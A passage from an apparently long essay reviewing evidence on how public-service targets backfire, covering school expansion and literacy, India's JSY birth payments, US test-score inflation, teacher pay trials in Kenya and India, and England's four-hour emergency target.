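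Adjusting for how many people went to school removes almost 2 points of the 4.6-point decline per decade among women, but makes little difference among men. The adjustment cannot separate the effect of weaker pupils from that of fuller classrooms, because expansion brings both. Changes in who attends therefore explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

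The abolition of school fees is a more direct test, since it brought in extra pupils from a known date. Le Nestour and colleagues examined 51 such reforms in 27 countries. Before the reforms, the share of children reaching grade five was growing by 0.7 points a year, and afterwards by 1.2. Quality was already falling by 0.2 points a year, then fell faster, by 0.6 points for women and 1.1 for men. In most countries the decline began before the reforms, so free schooling cannot have started it. It may have made the decline worse, though the results vary a lot. When men and women are counted separately, the trend in quality became significantly worse in 20 cases and better in 3, and did not change significantly in 27.

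Schools can also raise completion by making fewer children repeat a year, and a ministry under pressure to get everyone to the final grade could promote every pupil. This could matter a good deal, because among women with five grades of schooling, literacy was 12.1 points higher with an extra year spent repeating. Some of the countries with the best results, such as Burundi and Rwanda, make many pupils repeat. But adjusting for repetition hardly changed the long-run trend, so less repetition was not the main reason for it.

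Most of the people in the study had left primary school before the Millennium Development Goals could have affected them. Someone born in 1990 was already ten when the United Nations adopted the goals. The study is good evidence on half a century of rapid expansion, but much weaker evidence on what the global targets added.

### Schooling without literacy

Whether the fall in quality matters depends partly on what schooling is for. If girls benefit mainly from being at school, it may not matter much that many leave unable to read. Kaffenberger and Pritchett (2021), in *Effective Investment in Women's Futures*, examined this with surveys from 54 countries, covering about 855,000 women who had given birth. They compared how many had lost a child:

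| Schooling and literacy | Share who had lost a child |
|---|---|
| No schooling, cannot read | 38.5% |
| Six years of schooling, cannot read | 32.4% |
| Six years of schooling, can read a sentence without help | 20.9% |

Six years of school without literacy was associated with a difference of 6.1 points, and adding literacy was associated with a further 11.5 points. Kaffenberger and Pritchett found similar patterns for fertility, women's empowerment and how people manage money. In their preferred estimates, which correct for errors in measuring schooling and literacy, the gain from schooling with literacy was more than three times the usual estimate for schooling alone.

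These estimates are not presented as causal. Girls who learned to read may have had richer parents or lived nearer a decent hospital, and the table adjusts for neither. A scholarship programme in Cambodia provides better evidence. In 2008, some fourth-grade pupils received scholarships for merit and others for need. Nine years later, both kinds had increased time in school by about the same amount, but only the merit scholarships had improved learning or any other measured outcome. An official who looked only at years of schooling would have rated the two equally. However, winning a merit scholarship may also encourage a child in ways unrelated to the extra schooling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

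Schooling also appears to help even where pupils learn little. Nigeria introduced universal primary education in 1976, and one study cited by Kaffenberger and Pritchett suggests that an extra year of school reduced early childbearing there. Nigerian schools were already among the weakest in Le Nestour and colleagues' data. A girl who is in class at 14 is less likely to be married, however little she is learning. Enrolment therefore seems to be a worthwhile target for some outcomes but a weak one for others, such as child survival, for which reading seems to matter more.

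### Paying women to give birth in clinics

The Millennium Development Goals included cutting deaths before age five by two thirds and deaths of mothers by three quarters. Because deaths in childbirth are hard to count, the United Nations also tracked the share of births with a skilled attendant, a measure of service use.

India launched Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY), or "safe motherhood scheme", in April 2005. In the states where few women gave birth in clinics, the government offered 1,400 rupees (about $32) to every rural woman who delivered in a public one. This was about 28 days' pay for a casual labourer. Community health workers got up to 600 rupees for each woman they brought in. The scheme gave clinics no extra money for the additional births, though the wider health programme it belonged to did invest in buildings and staff.

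Many clinics lacked the staff to take more patients. *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care* (Andrew and Vera-Hernández, 2020) reports that two years before the launch, only 41.2% of districts in the target states had enough doctors, by the government's own standards, in their hospitals and larger health centres. Only 16.5% had enough nurses and midwives.

The scheme reached districts at different times between 2005 and 2007, so Andrew and Vera-Hernández could compare districts it had reached with those it had not. They used difference-in-differences, as Chen, Li and Lu did for Chinese cities. Districts that started early had not followed a different trend from the others in earlier years, which makes the comparison more credible. Their main outcome was perinatal death, meaning a stillbirth after 22 weeks of pregnancy or a death within seven days of birth.

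The scheme raised the share of births in clinics by 7.86 percentage points on average, from a base of about 22%, and by around 20 points after two years. Andrew and Vera-Hernández then split the districts at the median by how many beds, doctors and nurses their hospitals and larger health centres had had beforehand, relative to population:

| | Low-capacity districts | High-capacity districts |
|---|---|---|
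| Increase in share of births in clinics | 7.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Public-sector births per larger facility per day, before and after | 1.92 to 4.80 | 1.54 to 2.38 |
| Change in perinatal deaths | 0.90 points higher | No significant change |

The government's payments increased clinic births equally in high- and low-capacity districts, but in low-capacity districts they more than doubled the load on each facility. Perinatal deaths there rose by 0.90 percentage points, or 24.3% of the earlier rate of 3.7%. Clinic births and deaths rose together, which is worse than a weakened correlation between clinic use and survival. Deaths did not fall even in high-capacity districts, where staff had more room to absorb the extra patients.

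Andrew and Vera-Hernández argue that crowding must have harmed women who would have used a clinic anyway. If all the extra deaths had been among births that moved from home, moving would have added 0.90 / 7.69 = 11.7 percentage points to the risk of those births, which is implausible when the risk for all births was 3.7%. The argument is persuasive but relies on the central estimate, which is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in deaths runs from about 0.14 to 1.66 points. At the low end, the added risk would be less than 2 points, which a badly run clinic could well produce.

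Childhood vaccination also fell. Before the scheme, children aged nine months or older had received about 64% of the vaccines recommended for their age, excluding polio, which a separate programme handled. That share fell by 2.05 percentage points, and measles vaccination fell by 3.23 points. The likely explanation is the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a reward for one task draws effort from another.

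However, vaccination fell as much in high-capacity districts as in low-capacity ones. If overloaded clinics had been the only cause, it should have fallen more in the low-capacity districts. The payments to community health workers may explain the pattern better. These workers were also responsible for getting children vaccinated, and the new reward for bringing in pregnant women applied wherever they worked. Spare hospital capacity would then not have prevented the fall, because health workers were short of time.

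The journal version of *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care* (Andrew and Vera-Hernández, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about deaths in low-capacity areas. It adds that the scheme was particularly harmful in more complex births and worsened the care women received after birth.

### Studies that found fewer deaths, or no change

The first evaluation to cover all of India was more favourable. Lim and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2010) matched women who had received the cash with women who had not but were similar in wealth, caste, education, age and several other respects. The women who had received it had 3.7 fewer perinatal deaths per 1,000 pregnancies.

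Carvalho and Rokicki (2015), in *The impact of India's JSY conditional cash transfer programme*, obtained most of the original code and repeated this analysis. They found several mistakes, one of which had wrongly removed 13% of the observations. Correcting them barely changed the result, which became 3.8 fewer deaths per 1,000, so the mistakes do not explain the finding. Other ways of matching the women also gave similar national results. But Carvalho and Rokicki repeated only the matching analysis, so their replication cannot show whether matching was a good way to answer the question.

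Women received the cash because they had given birth in a clinic, so comparing recipients with non-recipients largely means comparing clinic births with home births. A crowded clinic can be safer than home and still more dangerous than it was before the payments began. Researchers could therefore find that the cash saved lives even if the scheme as a whole increased deaths.

Lim and colleagues' regional results also suggest that the matching missed an important difference between women who received the cash and women who did not. Outside the target states and the north-east, women who received the cash were only 6.6 percentage points more likely to have given birth in a clinic, yet they had 5.0 fewer perinatal deaths per 1,000 pregnancies. If the move to clinics explained this, every 1,000 births that moved would have avoided 5.0 / 0.066 ≈ 76 deaths, about twice as many as occur in 1,000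 births. Most likely, the women who received the cash were already healthier or better informed. When Lim and colleagues compared whole districts over time, they found no significant effect on deaths.

Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills (2015), in *Financial incentives in health*, also compared districts, using births from 2001 to 2008. They measured how far the scheme had spread by the share of women giving birth in public clinics who received the money. In districts where more than half received it, the share of births in clinics was about 8 percentage points higher than where hardly any did. They found no strong evidence that fewer newborns died, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. Deaths in the first month fell from 33.0 to 26.6 per 1,000 births over the period, so the scheme would have looked successful in a simple before-and-after comparison.

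The scheme had other, unplanned effects. More women breastfed within an hour of birth, which is good for the baby. More women became pregnant, perhaps because the government was paying for births. Some women switched from private clinics to public ones.

In *Equilibrium Effects of Incentivizing Public Services*, Kumar and Lal (2024) think this last effect helps explain why deaths did not fall. Private clinics had better survival rates than public ones, after adjusting for the risk of each pregnancy. Once the government paid women to use public clinics, poor women with high-risk pregnancies became 19% less likely to give birth in a private one. Switching from a private clinic to a public one does not change the share of births in clinics. Where public clinics were overcrowded, richer women left for private ones.

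Kumar and Lal used a newer statistical method and included towns and the states that Andrew and Vera-Hernández had left out. They too found no overall fall in perinatal deaths, and found that these deaths rose in low-capacity districts. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one method or one choice of states. But all these studies use rounds of the same household survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources.

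Maternal deaths in India fell from 398 per 100,000 live births in 1997–98 to 178 in 2010–12, but none of these studies shows whether the scheme's payments contributed, because deaths in childbirth are too rare for the surveys to detect an effect.

The harm to babies may also have been temporary if clinics later caught up with demand, but the evidence that they did is mixed at best. Tandon, Roder-DeWan and colleagues note in *Adverse birth outcomes among women with 'low-risk' pregnancies in India* that many births still take place in facilities that cannot perform a caesarean section or a blood transfusion. In Bihar, one of the original target states, emergency care has not kept pace with the number of women arriving, according to Down To Earth's *The delivery room divide*.

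Programmes in Malawi and Rwanda also moved births into clinics without improving health, according to research that Andrew and Vera-Hernández review. Results have often been better where governments improved the service while encouraging people to use it, as in Thailand and Turkey. When families in Tanzania received cash on condition that they visited a clinic, their reported sick days fell more in villages with more health workers.

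## Test scores, which can rise without the skill behind them

A child can attend school for years and learn very little, so many governments have made test scores a target as well as enrolment. Most of the evidence on the effects comes from the United States. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that 5 states rewarded or penalised schools for their results in 1994, and 36 did by 2000. The No Child Left Behind Act, in force from 2002, required every state to test its pupils each year, publish the results and penalise schools that kept falling short.

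Tests measure learning more directly than enrolment does, but they measure only some of it. In *A Measured Approach* (2008), Daniel Koretz, a testing specialist at Harvard, points out that they omit motivation, curiosity, creativity and the ability to work in groups. Most testing systems also skip some subjects and cover only part of the rest. A test score is therefore a subset proxy for schools' goals. In 1951, more than 20 years before Goodhart and Campbell, E. F. Lindquist, who helped to develop American standardised tests, warned that widespread use of a test would lower its correlation with the goal behind it, because teachers would start to teach what it measured.

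### How a score rises without matching learning

Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, separates two ways of teaching to a test. One is reallocation, in which teachers move time from untested material to tested material. Suppose a maths course has ten equally important topics, of which the test regularly covers four, and pupils have mastered 60% of each. Their teacher concentrates on the four tested topics, where mastery rises to 75%, while it slips to 55% on the other six. The test score rises by 15 points, but mastery of the whole course is now

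0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 55 = 63%,

a rise of only 3. Pupils really did improve on the four tested topics. The mistake is to treat those four as representative of all ten.

Scores can also rise through coaching, which exploits details of the test that have little to do with the subject. Exam questions on Pythagoras's theorem often use triangles with sides in whole-number ratios such as 3:4:5, and one guide to the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the common ratios. A pupil who does so can answer correctly without being able to apply the theorem to any other triangle. Koretz cites several studies of coaching on format. In one of them, a 2007 survey in three states by Hamilton and colleagues, teachers modelled their lessons on the test's question types or marking rules.

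Drilling works best when next year's questions look like last year's. Koretz, Linn and colleagues measured its effect in 1991, in a district that had recently switched tests. Scores dropped sharply when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave pupils the old test again, the pupils did much worse than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties, so scores can become inflated even when schools aren't threatened with closure.

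Schools can also choose which pupils to teach hardest. If a state judges a school by the share of pupils who pass, the school's rating does not rise when a very weak pupil improves but still fails. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach found that when Chicago's schools were judged this way, pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and maths but the weakest did not. It is even easier to exclude weak pupils from the results. Cullen and Reback found in 2006 that schools in Texas classified pupils as needing special education so that their scores would not count.

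Cheating can also raise scores. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) searched Chicago students' answer sheets for classes with suspicious runs of identical answers and unexpected jumps in scores. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Figlio and Winicki found a more innocent tactic in Virginia, where school districts whose schools faced penalties put more calories in lunches on test days.

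### Comparing a test that counts with one that doesn't

If pupils have become better readers, they should also do better on another reading test that nobody has prepared them for. American researchers usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for schools, as this audit measure. It typically tests about 1,750 pupils for each state, grade and subject. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test as a whole can cover much more of the subject than a state exam.

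Kentucky is an early and extreme case. In the 1990s the state paid or penalised schools according to their scores on a test that was supposed to measure much the same skills as NAEP. *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008) reports that between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state-test gain bogus. He and his colleague Sheila Barron put it at about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is enormous for two years.

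Kentucky's NAEP reading average later rose, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But the share of pupils excluded from the test also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%, which cast doubt on NAEP as a check on the state test. Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' state test results to estimate how they would have done on NAEP, and found that the gain was still about as large as first reported (Hoff 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*). Kentucky's pupils may therefore have eventually become better readers, several years after their state test scores first rose.

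The best-known case is Texas, where scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a Texas miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth-grade reading gains from 1994 to 1998 on the state test and on NAEP, the national test. Gains for different ethnic groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, roughly two to three times the NAEP gains of 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for others. For scale, much smaller classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading by about 0.25. Even the NAEP gains in Texas were mostly in line with the national trend. The exception was fourth-grade maths, where NAEP gains were well above those in the rest of the country but still much smaller than gains on the state test.

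The two tests also showed different trends in inequality. On the state test, the gap between white and black pupils shrank greatly, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. A ceiling effect could explain part of the narrowing, since the state test was easy enough that some pupils, more often white ones, got nearly everything right. Klein and colleagues also thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might be spending more time on test preparation.

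In 20 Texas schools, they gave about 2,000 fifth-graders three other tests of maths and science, a few weeks after the state exam. Among individual pupils, the state results correlated reasonably well with the others. Among school averages, the correlation almost disappeared:

| Tests compared | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between schools |
|---|---|---|
| The three extra tests with one another | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
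| State tests with the extra tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Averaging scores by school normally raises correlations, as it did for the three extra tests. On those tests, schools with more poor pupils scored lower, as they usually do, but on the state maths test they did not. One explanation is that some schools drilled harder for the state test than others. Drilling would raise everyone's scores in a school, so better pupils would still outscore their classmates, but a school's average would depend on its drilling as well as its pupils' skills. But with only 20 schools, a true correlation of 0.4 could easily have appeared as zero, and Klein and colleagues did not choose the schools to represent Texas.

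Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found considerable score inflation in several other states, including some with different testing systems. He also examined individual questions from Texas to find out why results on the state test and NAEP diverged. Some obvious differences, such as NAEP's written answers and its use of calculators and rulers, did not explain the gap. Differences in the skills and formats that the tests emphasised could account for the extra gains among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders. So younger pupils may have made real progress on what the state tested, while part of the older pupils' gain remains unexplained.

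Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, argues that matching a state's test more closely to its curriculum is not enough to solve score inflation. He recommends attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and more room for professional judgement.

### Objections to the audits

NAEP may understate what pupils know in any given year, because they have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. But Klein and colleagues reply that if pupils make equally little effort every year, the change in scores between years will still be about right. Effort could explain the Texas results only if pupils tried less and less on NAEP, or harder and harder on the state test. The second is possible, since the state test came to matter more, but a score that rises because pupils try harder on the day has still risen without a matching gain in learning.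 The three tests without consequences also ranked the 20 Texas schools in much the same order, which would be surprising if pupils had just been guessing.

Richard Phelps, a testing researcher, thinks Koretz and others are wrong about what causes score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames lax test security, whether or not the stakes are high. (Lake Wobegon is a fictional town where all the children are above average.) Even Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, a fierce attack on Koretz, accepts that score inflation is real and common, so the dispute is about its cause and size. Nonpartisan Education Review also lists dozens of studies of coaching and concludes that its effects are modest.

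Test security clearly matters. In Texas, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and the state published the questions afterwards. But high stakes give people a reason to exploit weak security, and Chicago's teachers cheated more when they had more to gain. The coaching studies are less relevant here because many concern short courses for university entrance exams, whereas a school can reorganise a whole year of lessons around a test.

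### What newer comparisons add

The early audits covered a few states and ignored sampling error in NAEP. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) corrects for this error, using fourth- and eighth-grade reading and maths results from across the country between 2009 and 2024. It compares 628 pairs of two-year trends, excluding the three-year gap around the pandemic and any period in which a state changed its test.

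State tests still showed more progress than NAEP, by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier studies had found a difference of about 0.08, and the Texas reading results imply between 0.09 and 0.17, so the typical bias is now smaller than the famous cases suggest. But a bias of 0.05 every two years would reach 0.25 in a decade if a state kept the same test that long. The bias can also determine whether scores appear to have risen over a period. From 2015, again leaving out the pandemic gap, scores rose by an average of 0.041 every two years on state tests and fell by 0.008 on NAEP.

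After the correction for sampling error, the correlation between state and NAEP trends was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 since 2015. The second figure could be as high as 0.87 if states make sizeable errors in putting each year's test on the same scale as the last. Results from the two kinds of test therefore match moderately well on which states are improving, but much less well on how much. Progress varied far more between states on their own tests than on NAEP. By Reardon and colleagues' estimates, a state that gained an extra 0.10 on its own test would typically have gained only about 0.02 more on NAEP.

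Their results also weaken some of the older evidence. More than half of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes since 2009 was sampling error, or close to it, so a slight fall like Kentucky's between 1992 and 1994 could easily be chance, although the rise of three quarters of a standard deviation on the other test could not.

It is less clear that pressure explains the remaining bias. In 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that left most penalties to the states, but the bias was about the same in 2022–24 (0.052) as in 2009–11 (0.056). Part of it may arise because schools teach what their state requires, which NAEP covers less closely. Large changes in learning appear on both tests. Between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools, average scores fell by 0.154 on state tests and 0.126 on NAEP.

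Pressure may also have led pupils to learn more. Carnoy and Loeb found that NAEP maths scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability. The evidence on No Child Left Behind itself depends on the comparison used. In a review for Education Next, Dee and Jacob note that Bruce Fuller and colleagues found slower fourth-grade progress on NAEP after the law. But progress might have slowed anyway. Dee and Jacob's own study has a better design because it includes a comparison group. It compared states that already had similar systems, where the law changed less, with states that did not, and found a substantial gain in fourth-grade maths but none in reading.

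### What happened to the pupils later

NAEP is itself only a test, and parents and governments care about test scores mainly because they expect them to lead to something else, such as a degree or a better job. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed 887,713 pupils who started at Texas high schools between 1995 and 1999 and checked their earnings at about age 25.

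Texas rated each school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. The rating depended mainly on the share of pupils who passed exams in reading, writing and maths. Only the worst result among the school's main ethnic and income groups counted. To be Acceptable, a high school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and this minimum rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. The minimum for Recognized rose from 70% to 80%. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk of a lower rating the next without having changed.

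Deming and colleagues used pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds to estimate each school's risk of missing the required standard. They then compared year groups in the same school, some of which faced a standard the school might miss and some of which did not. The table shows the effects for all pupils and for those who had already failed an eighth-grade exam. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

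| Outcome | Risk of lowest rating: all pupils | Risk of lowest rating: weak pupils | Chance of higher rating: all pupils | Chance of higher rating: weak pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +0.8 points | +4.7 points | +0.6 points* | −0.4 points* |
| Attended a four-year college | +0.6 points | +1.9 points | −0.7 points* | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +0.4 points | +1.3 points | −0.3 points* | −0.7 points |
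| Annual earnings at 25 | +$141* | +$298 | −$232* | −$748 |

Where schools were trying to avoid the lowest rating, weak pupils also scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in maths and earned about 2% more. The increase in the share who got degrees was small in absolute terms but about 30% of the usual rate for such pupils. Where schools were close to the Recognized rating, weak pupils earned about 5% less. Few weak pupils attended those schools, so the Education Next article on the study concludes that the gains and losses for weak pupils roughly cancelled out across the state.

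The two groups of schools faced the same exam but had different easy ways to improve their rating. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, a year group averaged 212 pupils, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. If the same share passed in tenth grade, removing four failing pupils from the count would have raised the pass rate by only about one point, so such a school had to teach many pupils more maths. Weak pupils there completed more maths courses, including some beyond the level of the exam, and there is some evidence that schools added staff to remedial classes.

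Schools near the Recognized rating averaged only 114 pupils a year, 84% of whom had passed, so removing four failing pupils would have raised their pass rate by about three points. Special education pupils did not count towards the rating, and weak pupils in these schools became 2.4 percentage points more likely to be classified as special education for the first time, more than double the usual rate. The classification also excused them from the exam otherwise required to graduate. Weak pupils in these schools also completed fewer maths courses.

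This explanation of why the schools behaved differently is convincing, but relabelling cannot account for all the harm. If only the newly labelled pupils had lost earnings, each would have had to lose $748 / 0.024 ≈ $31,000 a year, more than twice what weak pupils earned on average. Either these schools also neglected weak pupils whom they did not relabel, or the estimated loss is too large. Deming and colleagues report that the losses disappear after adjusting for special education status, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the pressure itself changed who had that status.

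The study also cannot show whether Texas was right to rate its schools at all, because every school in it faced the same system. It does show that pressure to raise test scores can improve pupils' lives even when the scores are easy to inflate. In the same decade that younger pupils' reading scores rose faster than their reading ability, pressure on the same family of tests helped some academically weak teenagers get degrees. As with China's clean air rules, a minimum standard seems to have worked better than a reward, though in Texas this was largely because schools near the minimum had no easy way to avoid teaching.

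### Two trials of paying teachers

Researchers can better isolate the effect of incentives by choosing at random which schools get them. Two well-known trials did this in poor rural areas, with rewards worth only a few per cent of a teacher's annual pay, and found opposite results.

In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010) studied a programme that gave teachers prizes if their school was among the highest-scoring or most-improved in district exams. The programme penalised schools for pupils who missed the exam, so that teachers could not gain by keeping weak pupils away, and more pupils took it. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held extra sessions to prepare pupils for the exam. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams, so the added effort mostly did not carry over.

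In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011) studied bonuses for teachers whose pupils improved in maths and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the comparison schools. They also did better on questions designed to test understanding rather than memory. Their scores were higher in science and social studies too, by 0.11 and 0.18, although no bonus depended on those subjects. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the tasks behaved as complements. A child who reads more fluently can learn more from a science textbook and read the questions in a science test.

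Teacher absence did not fall in India either, but teachers in the bonus schools reported doing more when they were present, such as giving extra classes and setting more homework. In theory, a narrow target does no harm only if teachers have spare capacity. These teachers had some in their working day, and they used it in ways that helped untargeted subjects.

Several differences might explain why the Kenyan gains were so much narrower. The Indian tests included unfamiliar questions that drilling would not have helped with much. Indian teachers could also earn a bonus however well other schools did, whereas Kenyan schools competed for a limited number of prizes. Kenyan teachers were preparing pupils for an established exam whose style they knew. Neither trial varied these features separately, so it is unclear which mattered. Both trials also used small rewards over two years, so the results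 cannot rule out that larger rewards would have led Indian teachers to give up science lessons for maths.

### What test scores miss about teachers

Science and social studies are school subjects that pupils learn partly by reading, but a teacher's influence on how pupils behave may be further from anything a test measures. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), the economist Kirabo Jackson estimated how much individual ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina changed their pupils' test scores and, separately, their absences, suspensions, course grades and chance of repeating the year. These other outcomes reflect traits such as effort and self-control as well as knowledge.

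Teachers who raised test scores were only slightly more likely than others to improve behaviour, and a teacher's effect on behaviour better predicted whether pupils would finish high school. With both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as with scores alone. A school that promoted or dismissed teachers purely on test results would therefore overlook many of those who do the most to keep pupils from dropping out. This would happen even if nobody drilled, coached or cheated, because the skills of raising scores and improving behaviour were only weakly correlated to begin with.

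If teachers were also rewarded for improving pupils' behaviour, the measures of behaviour could improve even if the behaviour didn't. Teachers decide their own pupils' grades, and schools decide which pupils to suspend and which should repeat a year. Jackson's measures were informative partly because no teacher's pay depended on them.

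## Hospital and clinic targets, which can move effort toward counted care

Health care is a good place to study what happens to the outcomes a target ignores. Harm from neglected care can appear within a month, whereas the damage from a school neglecting something its tests leave out may take years to appear. Death registers also record the harm regardless of which services the government rewards.

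### England's four-hour target

In 2000 the British government announced that patients in England should spend no more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within that time, a threshold the government lowered to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed it in any week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, compared with the average of $140 it received per emergency patient. Hospitals bought software that flagged patients as their deadline approached, and most hired staff to track how long patients had been there.

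The rule set no standard for the treatment itself. A doctor could comply by sending home someone who needed watching, or by admitting a patient to a ward only to meet the time limit.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no obvious comparison group, because the target covered every hospital in England and nobody had collected waiting times systematically before it began. But the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval rises very sharply just before four hours, which only the target can plausibly explain. They therefore used what economists call a bunching method. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left before three hours or after about six hours and forty minutes, assuming that the target did not affect them, and used it to estimate how many would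 have left at each point in between without the target.

By this estimate, the target shortened visits in the affected range by 21 minutes on average. It saved 59 minutes for patients who left before four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer.

Deaths are harder to compare. Patients who need longer visits tend to be sicker, so moving them forward raises the death rate among those who leave before four hours, even if the target harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate that this change in the mix would produce by itself:

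expected rate = (share who would have left in time anyway) × (their death rate)
\+ (share moved forward) × (death rate among those who would have stayed longer).

Suppose 60% of the patients who left between three and four hours would have done so anyway, with a death rate of 2.5%, and the other 40% came from a group with a death rate of 3.5%. The expected rate is 2.9%. If only 2.5% died, the target prevented four deaths per 1,000 patients. The actual estimates were similar:

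| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | 4.6 percentage points higher |
| Tests in the emergency department | 0.1 more per patient |
| Cost of care over 30 days | About 5% higher |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 points lower, a fall of 14% |
| Deaths within a year | 0.3 points lower, a fall of 3% |

Many of the extra admissions were probably made to meet the four-hour target, since they did not significantly increase procedures or days in hospital. Deaths still fell, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* puts the reduction at around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14% estimate in the 2023 journal version of the paper.

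Either shorter waits or extra admissions could have saved these patients. To find out which, Gruber and colleagues first compared diagnoses. The target shortened waits most for the most dangerous conditions, and deaths from those conditions also fell most, but admissions for them rose no more than for others. They then compared days when the wards were full with days when they had room. On crowded days the target led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and the effect on deaths was much the same. Both results favour shorter waits as the explanation, as do the causes of death. About 70% of the reduction in deaths came from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need fast treatment, while deaths from cancer, where an hour should matter little, did not fall significantly.

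### How far to trust the fall in deaths

The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were no healthier than similar patients who still stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried only those who looked safe to move, the target would appear to save lives when it did not. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing characteristics that the deadline could not change. The hurried patients were about as old as expected and had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. Doctors also had few patients to choose from, because a typical department had only three or four approaching the deadline at once. But the recorded characteristics explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, so doctors may still have chosen patients based on unrecorded signs of illness.

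The effect also looks large for the time saved. Dividing 21 minutes by 59 suggests that the target moved a little over a third of the affected patients. If only they benefited, waiting about an hour less cut their risk of death by roughly one percentage point. Another English study, summarised in Medical Xpress' *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (2022), found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours, or 1.2 percentage points. Those patients were all ill enough to need a bed, and they waited at least two hours beyond the target. The true reduction in deaths may therefore be smaller than 14%, though both studies suggest that long waits increase the risk of death. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) cites a Canadian study that also found more deaths after longer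 waits.

Staff might also have taken time from patients outside the affected range. When many people were close to the deadline, new arrivals with a predicted stay of more than three hours waited longer, so staff did shift effort away from them. Gruber and colleagues found no such delay among new arrivals with shorter predicted stays. But they followed only emergency patients, so they would have missed it if the extra admissions crowded the wards and harmed people already there, or delayed planned operations.

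The comparison is with a hospital that has the same staff and software but no deadline, so it does not measure the total effect of what hospitals did after 2004 to prepare for the target.

### Gaming, and the failures at Mid Staffordshire

The target began as part of a wider system of performance management in England. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe it as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it with Soviet planning. They do not deny that the system shortened waits, but they collected cases of gaming. Some hospitals, for example, kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the clock started only when a patient came in.

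In the most troubling example, an eye hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Waiting times for new patients did improve, so checking those figures would not have revealed the harm. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* explains that when hospitals report meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well. The hospitals might have neglected unmeasured care, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or falsified the figures.

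The best-known failure was at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where patients suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009. Some lay in soiled bedding or could not reach food and water. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, reported in 2009 that receptionists without medical training had been assessing emergency patients. Managers had also pulled doctors away from seriously ill patients to treat minor cases that were about to pass the four-hour limit.

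Robert Francis, who chaired the later public inquiry, concluded in 2013 that the trust had pursued access targets, balanced finances and foundation status, which would give it more independence, at the expense of acceptable care. The access targets were therefore only one cause. The trust had cut more than 150 posts to save £10 million, which left the remaining staff with little time for anything managers weren't checking. Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 more patients had died than expected, but Francis warned against treating such statistics as a count of avoidable deaths.

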